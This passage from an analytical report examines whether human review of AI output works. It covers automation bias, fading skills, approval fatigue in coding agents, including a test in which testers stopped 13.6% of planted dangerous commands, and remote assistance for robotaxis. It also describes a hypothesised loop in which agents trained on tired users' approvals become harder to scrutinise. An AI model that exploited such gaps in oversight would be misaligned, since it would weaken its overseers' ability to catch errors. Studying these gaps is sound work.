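Lijo also collected published studies that measured both time and quality. Most compared people who had an AI tool with people who did not.

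| Who did the work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers on one set programming task | 56% less | No clear change |
| People doing writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consultants, on tasks that suited the AI | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Consultants, on a task chosen to defeat it | 18–30% less | Wrong answers up by 14–25 percentage points |
| Less-skilled customer support staff | 30% more cases resolved per hour | Better |
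| The most skilled support staff | Little or no gain | Slightly worse |
| Physicians | 119 seconds more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |
| Experienced open-source developers | 19% more | No clear change |

The consultants' results, from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, show why time spent on a task is a poor measure by itself. On the task chosen to be beyond the AI's ability, people without it took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. The AI therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, and few wrong answers given to a consulting client could be fixed that quickly.

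AI lengthened the work in two of the studies. Physicians tested by Goh and colleagues took two minutes longer with AI, but their reasoning improved. Software developers studied by Becker and colleagues at the research group METR showed no such gain. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real issues in software they knew well, with early-2025 AI tools allowed on some issues and forbidden on others. Their estimates of how much AI had sped them up were about 40 percentage points too high, so employees' own estimates of time saved deserve little trust.

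Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the kind of average. The typical issue took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%. Because developers did each issue only once, either with or without AI, the data cannot show which issues AI helped with, and their share could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. With only 16 developers, one reasonable way of calculating the margin of error gives a range that just includes no slowdown.

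In METR's follow-up with tools from late 2025, returning developers instead took about 18% less time with AI, though there were only nine of them and METR warned that the sample might be skewed. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to what developers would experience today.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the GDPval formula. It uses two expert versions of each of the 220 tasks, one made without AI and one with it, and the time each took. The assisted times include writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time, a speed-up of roughly 1.3 times.

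The formula would have predicted a larger speed-up. The experts used two of Anthropic's Claude models, and one of them, Opus 4.7, matches or beats experts on GDPval 80.3% of the time, according to OpenAI's April release. With that rate and 4.5-minute drafts, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.1.

Part of the gap may be time spent improving work that was already acceptable. Zeinali and colleagues also had GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model, do the tasks alone. It matched the assisted experts only about half as often as it matched the unaided ones, which suggests that the assisted work was better. But an AI judge made those comparisons, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 cases. The other Claude model may also have been weaker, and the averages use different weights. Even so, a measured 1.3 is a reason to treat the 2.0 to 2.3 calculated for GPT-5.5 as optimistic.

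### Cheap checks and expensive ones

In GDPval, review took about 27% as long as doing the work, but this share varies greatly between tasks. A programmer and a lawyer might each have a job that takes four hours by hand and that an AI system can draft in five minutes.

The programmer wants a function that converts dates between formats and already has automatic tests for it. Running the tests takes seconds, and reading the code takes perhaps 20 minutes. The lawyer wants every past case on a point of law. Looking up the cases on the AI's list might take 40 minutes and would reveal any that were invented or irrelevant. But the lawyer has to repeat the search to find out whether the list leaves out an important case.

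| Task and check | Minutes to draft and check | Share of usable drafts needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code: run the tests, read the code | 25 | 10% |
| Legal search: check only the listed cases | 45 | 19% |
| Legal search: also look for missing cases | 245 | 102% |

A full check of the legal search always takes longer than doing the search by hand, because the system would have to produce usable drafts 102% of the time to break even. A lawyer who wants to save time has to accept some risk that a case is missing. The partial check is faster, at 45 minutes, only because it cannot find missing cases.

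Tests can also miss mistakes, since they catch only the ones their author thought of. In the METR data, when developers could use AI, they spent 14.9 minutes per issue on fixes after a colleague's review, compared with 9.7 minutes when they could not. The difference could be due to chance.

Lijo uses a simple mathematical model to argue that easier checking does more for quality than a better AI does. Suppose an error, where there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and c minutes to put right if it escapes. Each further minute of checking is less likely to turn anything up than the last. A reviewer who wants to waste as little time as possible should stop when the chance that an error remains has fallen to about

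κ ÷ (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the escape rate is 0.85%. The expression does not include the AI's own error rate, so if the AI improves from 10% wrong drafts to 2%, the reviewer spends less time checking but still lets through about 0.85%. This holds until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. If errors become twice as easy to find, the escape rate halves.

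The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong, which is a strong assumption. Nobody has tested this prediction on people. Still, the model suggests that an employer should ask an AI system for tests with its code, a list of every change to a document, and a link from each figure to its source. A link to the relevant passage in each case would shorten the lawyer's 40-minute check but would not help to find the missing cases.

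## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on automated factories and aircraft, explains why people struggle to catch the rare failures of a machine that usually works. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but no longer gets the everyday practice needed to handle them. Someone who once ran a plant by hand but has since spent years watching a computer run it may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when something unusual has already gone wrong.

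Bainbridge also thought the job was close to self-contradictory. A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is working correctly. If the computer weighs more measurements than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

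Supervisors of AI systems miss errors because their attention drifts when failures are rare, they trust the machine's answer over their own judgment, they tire of approving one request after another, or they forget how to do the work. The remedy depends on the cause, since a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who can no longer read a scan unaided.

### Twenty errors in a thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer spends 1.5 minutes on each output, or 25 hours in all, and never rejects a correct one.

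| | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 18 | 8 |
| Escaped errors | 2 | 12 |
| Review time per error caught | 1.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Share of outputs approved | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Both reviewers cost the same, but the weaker one misses six times as many errors. At $5 a check, the better reviewer is worth paying if an error costs more than about $278, and the weaker one if an error costs more than $625.

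A manager might not notice the difference, because both reviewers approve nearly everything. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the outputs, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that anyone is reading them.

A more accurate AI system may not help as much as expected. Suppose it improves from 20 errors per 1,000 outputs to 5, and the better reviewer, who now sees an error only once in 200 outputs, catches 40% of them instead of 90%. Three errors then escape instead of two, although the system makes a quarter as many.

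### Attention when failures are rare

Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings did not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of watching, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

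On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in.

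The operator was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian for the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

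The operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. In the commentary *Death By Uber 4*, human factors specialist Green objects that so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so the NTSB should not have listed her failure first.

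Green's point explains why attention drifts, but the show was already playing when the trip began, so the operator did not lose focus after half an hour of trying to watch. Still, 73 quiet trips may well have persuaded her that watching was unnecessary. Uber was well placed to notice, since the car had a camera facing her, yet a few months earlier it had given her a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

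Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated the factory braking system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but this fairly simple automatic safeguard would probably have saved the woman's life despite the human supervisor's failure to prevent the crash.

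### Wrong answers that look right

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

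*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested the first kind with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggested ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
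| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it does not show how they would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports another experiment, with 223 health professionals, that included this baseline. Correct advice helped them a great deal, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. A lawyer is therefore most likely to trust a list of cases when it is hard to check for omissions.

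People also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must often have failed to use its advice.

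*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as a reviewer does. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

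That average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two of the pooled results, from a single set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
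| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule an AI. The people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no sound basis for correcting an AI that was right 73% of the time.

These experiments are now history as far as the AI systems are concerned. If the pattern still holds, though, it becomes more important as AI improves, because the AI will be the stronger party in more and more tasks. It would then be a mistake to assume that adding a reviewer can only make things safer. (The experiments measured accuracy and similar outcomes, so they do not bear on supervision that exists to satisfy a law or to make someone accountable.)

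Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people an unfair test. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers reporting the experiments included a condition with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. When people got explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. The 0.30 gain is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and no study varied the feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern. It is still plausible that an airline's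 reviewer who never hears which refunds were wrong would never learn when to distrust the agent.

### Skills that fade

Feedback cannot help much if the reviewer is losing the ability to do the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

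The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, about six fewer in every hundred. With the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

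The comparison was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. In expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. The drop may therefore reflect a heavier workload.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of patients before they had an AI tool, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they gave it up.

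Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Poles may have formed a habit of looking less carefully, rather than lost a skill, and that habit would fade once the tool was gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Either way, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak so far. Neither study tests Bainbridge's longer-term worry that people who learned the work by hand may supervise well while their successors never learn it.

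Loss of skill would affect support as well as supervision. If an airline stops checking its refund agent's replies and only answers the agent's questions, it no longer needs anyone to stay alert for rare mistakes. It still needs someone who can settle the hardest cases, and that person starts without knowing what has been going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an urgent request for help doesn't have time to do that.

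### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents makes these problems worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent typically stops repeatedly to ask its user for permission to continue. The user has their own work to finish, and the record of the agent's plans, reasoning and tool calls is long, fast-moving and spread over several places. After enough harmless requests, users develop approval fatigue and approve without paying close attention. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they become worse at judging it.

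Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions of the agent on it. A tired user tends to approve whatever is fluent, confident and easy to skim. Training on those approvals would make the agents' output more fluent and confident, and harder to scrutinise.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a hypothesis. Their evidence that agent users lose judgment comes partly from developers' own accounts and partly from studies of people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays, which is different from supervising an agent. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page and leaves the user to judge it, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. This is a reasonable argument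 that adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Better evidence of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, announced that an automatic check would replace these requests for most subscribers unless they chose otherwise. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. As in the worked example, users could have been clicking without reading, or nearly all the commands could have been safe, and Anthropic accepts that most probably were safe. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything, but a user may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it contains an error.

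Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which part of their behaviour was under study.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 | 89.0% |
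| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's figures, since the testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check allowed. Adding the testers to the check would have raised its catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

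The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic therefore also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded these sessions and judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But flagged sessions are not typical, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

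Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures, and on all of them the automatic check matched or beat manual review. Independent researchers could test the claim by repeating the experiment with developers working on their own projects. Even if the true human catch rate were three times as high, it would only be about 41%, close to that of the weaker reviewer in the worked example. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

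### Conditions under which people do better

None of this means that people cannot supervise AI. The bird-watchers in the pooled experiments could check the machine's answer against their own knowledge, and the combination did better than either alone. Doctors who meet the patient are in a similar position. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, some doctors saw patients whom an AI chatbot had already interviewed. The researchers could not distinguish these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot's help, in diagnosis, treatment or any other part of the consultation they examined. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

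Time and authority matter too, though fewer experiments isolate them. In the test-grading study by Faas and colleagues, the hurried reviewers preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so creates an illusion of human control. But that power is not enough by itself, since the Uber operator and the driver in the Tesla case were both able to brake.

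The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are mostly ways to create better conditions. Many of them match a particular cause of missed errors.

| Cause | Remedies | Likely drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting attention | Breaks, shorter shifts, rotation between tasks | More staff |
| Automation bias | Reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's | Little time saved |
| Approval fatigue | Fewer requests, with related actions grouped into one review | More happens before anyone looks |
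| Loss of skill | Regular work without AI | Slower work while practising |

They also recommend that reviewers not benefit when the output is approved, and that employers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Few companies could adopt all the recommendations without giving up much of what they gained from AI. For example, recording an independent answer first can take as long as doing the task by hand, so it is practical only for a few important decisions.

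Planting errors takes less time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest slipping known mistakes into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If an airline added 50 bad drafts to each reviewer's queue, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would find about 45, and one who catches 40% would find about 20. The test would take 75 minutes of each reviewer's time and would measure the share of errors they catch, which the approval rate doesn't show. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. An airline could reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and pointing them out afterwards, which would also give reviewers the feedback that most of the pooled experiments lacked.

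To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. An airline reviewer could spend about an hour a week processing ten refund requests without the agent. Reviewers need more of this practice as the agent improves, because they seldom have to correct it and so get little practice from the job itself. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training people.

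## What happened when robotaxis lost their safety drivers?

People are bad at watching for rare failures, so a company may be tempted to stop paying them to watch. Robotaxi companies have done this on public roads. At first, their cars had an employee at the wheel, as Uber's test car did in Tempe, but many now carry passengers with the driver's seat empty. These cars no longer have supervisors, but staff in remote offices still help when a car gets stuck.

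### From the driver's seat to a remote office

Companies usually remove the driver in stages. At first a safety driver sits behind the wheel and can steer or brake at any moment. Some companies then move that person to another seat. In April 2022, for instance, Beijing let the search company Baidu and the self-driving start-up Pony.ai carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as long as a safety supervisor rode in the front passenger seat. In the last stage the employee leaves the car, and any help comes over a data link.

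The middle stage, with a supervisor in the passenger seat, looks like a weak safeguard because the supervisor has to stay just as alert as a safety driver but has no steering wheel or brake pedal. However, it more often lets the company see how the car handles a situation on its own, which a safety driver prevents by taking over early.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and took eleven years to offer the public rides with no employee in the car. It started in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute that insurers fund.

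Tesla moved faster, at least in its announcements. It opened a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, and about seven months later its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that it was removing the monitors. Another seven months passed before the whole Austin fleet appeared to run without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the cars. Over two weeks in August 2026 it recorded 170 trips in Austin by 54 cars, none with a monitor, according to DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员*, a news brief written by software. Previously, only 28 cars without monitors had been active across six markets.

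| Company | Cars with no employee on board | Fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Phoenix, from 2020 | About 3,000 cars (February 2026) |
| Baidu | Wuhan and Chongqing, from August 2022 | Over 1,000 cars (May 2025) |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, from March 2023 | 961 cars (November 2025) |
| Tesla | Austin, from about January 2026 | 1,107 Cybercabs on Texas's register (November 2026) |

The dates in the table differ too much to rank the companies by size. Pony.ai, for example, planned to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. Tesla's figure counts registered Cybercabs, its new two-seat robotaxis, which began paid rides in Austin on 3 September, according to Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the registered cars, so the register probably overstates how many are in service.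 But it also leaves out Tesla's older Model Y robotaxis.

The gap between Tesla and Waymo is much wider in miles driven. Tesla announced in September that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo's cars were already covering that distance every two days in February. Tesla had earlier claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At Waymo's human benchmark crash rate for Austin, a human driver would be in only about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's clean record was weak evidence of safety.

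### What remote assistants do

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven self-driving companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a company that runs driverless trucks, compares the remote assistant's job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human trucker. The assistant might explain an unusual road closure, for example, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

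Waymo's reply, published with Interiano's, describes a similar arrangement. If a delivery van blocks a car's lane, the car's software sends a question, which Waymo's system assigns to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant looks at the scene and might suggest a path around the van. The software compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors show, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one case, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. The assistant then returns to a shared pool and takes the next question, which may come from a different car and be as simple as whether the cabin is clean.

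Waymo's assistants answer a car's question in seconds on average. The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo reports that the "vast majority" of questions resolve themselves before an assistant answers. Nobody watches a car that has not asked for help. Tesla's assistants likewise monitor a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will.

The assistants' job includes approving some individual actions. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, assistants approve manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The assistant is a human in the loop for those manoeuvres, although the vehicle can still reject them if the road has changed.

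Tesla gives its assistants the most control. They can nudge a car a short distance, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its route. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph, but they may take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This matters more for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a rescuer to use. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk said on 3 December that Tesla staff still move stuck vehicles remotely.

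Waymo has a much more limited tool, which can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

Latency, the delay in the data link, matters more for remote driving than for remote advice. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 4.4 feet in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey what its latency is. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, but the difference matters little for advice when an answer takes several seconds anyway.

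### The intervention rates that companies withhold

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can tell whether its cars need help every few miles or once a week.

The companies gave various reasons. Tesla cited trade secrets. May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that companies count sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure, since its cars resolve most of them without help. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions that led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. Waymo reported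 that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but it gave no figures to verify this.

Every company also assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His report casts doubt on this by citing the NTSB, the agency that investigated the Uber crash. The agency found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

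A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, as the car with the cyclist did. But when it requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Remote support can therefore add errors as well as prevent them, and one incident is not enough to show how often this happens.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo for basing about half of its assistants overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The report does not establish whether the assistant in the school bus case was overseas or held an American licence.

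### Forty-three cars for each assistant

Waymo withheld its intervention rate, but it did publish staffing and fleet numbers. Its blog post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant on duty. Each week, the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

Seventy assistants on duty for all 168 hours of a week provide 11,760 assistant-hours. The weekly totals therefore come to at least 340 miles and 34 rides per assistant-hour. Assuming the cars average 20 mph, each assistant-hour supports about 17 hours of driving. This ratio is lower than 43 because a car spends much of the week parked or charging.

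A safety driver would have to be present for all 17 of those hours. At 20 mph, the average ride takes about 30 minutes of driving, including the empty miles before and after it, and less than two minutes of an assistant's paid time. Removing the safety driver has therefore cut the human time spent on driving and remote help by about 94%.

These figures put only a loose limit on the intervention rate. If each answer took a minute, assistants working without pause could answer one request for every 5.7 miles driven. If they spent a twentieth of their time answering, they would handle one every 113 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo published.

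Goldman Sachs estimates six vehicles per worker, rising to 26 by 2035, which is far fewer than 43. The two figures may not conflict, because they may count different workers. Waymo's 70 assistants are those on duty at any one time. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo would need to employ about 294 assistants, or one for about every ten cars, before allowing for holidays and training.

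| Who counts as a worker | Workers for 3,000 cars | Cars per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistants on duty now | 70 | 43 |
| Assistants employed, at 40 hours a week | 294 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs's estimate | 500 | 6 |
| Goldman Sachs's estimate for 2035 | 115 | 26 |

The last two rows apply Goldman's ratios to a fleet of Waymo's size. Waymo also relies on mechanics, cleaners, charging staff and people who fetch stranded cars. Counting another 206 workers would lower its ratio from ten to Goldman's six, and in its letter Waymo mentions hundreds of such jobs in the cities it serves. Goldman's estimate could easily agree with Waymo's figures if Goldman means everyone who keeps the cars running. But if it means only the remote assistants on duty, Waymo had already passed the 2035 forecast by February 2026.

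A company that wants to look autonomous will prefer the first row. A company deciding whether robotaxis are cheaper than human drivers needs a count of everyone it pays, because it saves little if it replaces a driver with a cleaner, a mechanic and a share of an assistant. (What remote assistance is like as a job is a separate matter.)

### Why a shared pool works on ordinary days

One assistant can serve so many cars because the cars seldom need help at the same time. If each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour, for a minute on average, that makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 assistants busy all the time.

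Exactly 50 assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive at random. In some minutes 60 cars might ask and in others 40, and time that assistants spend idle in a quiet minute does not help in the next busy one. A standard formula for call centres, known as Erlang C, gives the margin needed:

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
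| 51 | 84% | 50 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 5 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | Under 1 second |
| 70 | 0.5% | Close to zero |

With 70 assistants shared across the whole fleet, hardly any car waits. If each assistant looked after a fixed group of about 43 cars, with the same total staff and the same requests, the average wait would be two and a half minutes, because some assistants would have several cars waiting while others had nothing to do. A larger fleet also needs proportionally fewer spare assistants, so the number of cars per assistant can rise as the fleet grows, even if the cars do not improve.

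The formula assumes that each car's need for help is independent of the others'. If something makes every car need help five times as often, the work rises to 250 minutes every minute, but 70 assistants can do only 70. At first the queue grows by 180 cars a minute. If cars stop while they wait, about 1,200 will be stopped within ten minutes.

The queue stops growing only because waiting cars do not send new requests. It levels off with about 840 cars moving and 2,160 stopped, and each stopped car waits about half an hour for an answer. To keep up, the company would need more than 250 assistants, or about one for every 12 cars, and nearly all of the extra staff would be idle on an ordinary day.

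When cities share a pool of assistants, a surge of requests from one city also delays cars in the others, unless the company reserves some assistants for those cities or answers the most urgent requests first.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

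SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described the consequences after a public hearing in March 2026. Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two themselves. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

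At the hearing, Waymo apologised and blamed a surge in requests for remote help. It declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier. It also would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

In the commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith considered other explanations. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Smith also speculated that poor sorting of requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. For example, some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might help a car that still could not move. Waymo's account supports the queue as the main cause but does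 not rule out poor sorting. The company has since told the city that it now ranks operational problems by priority.

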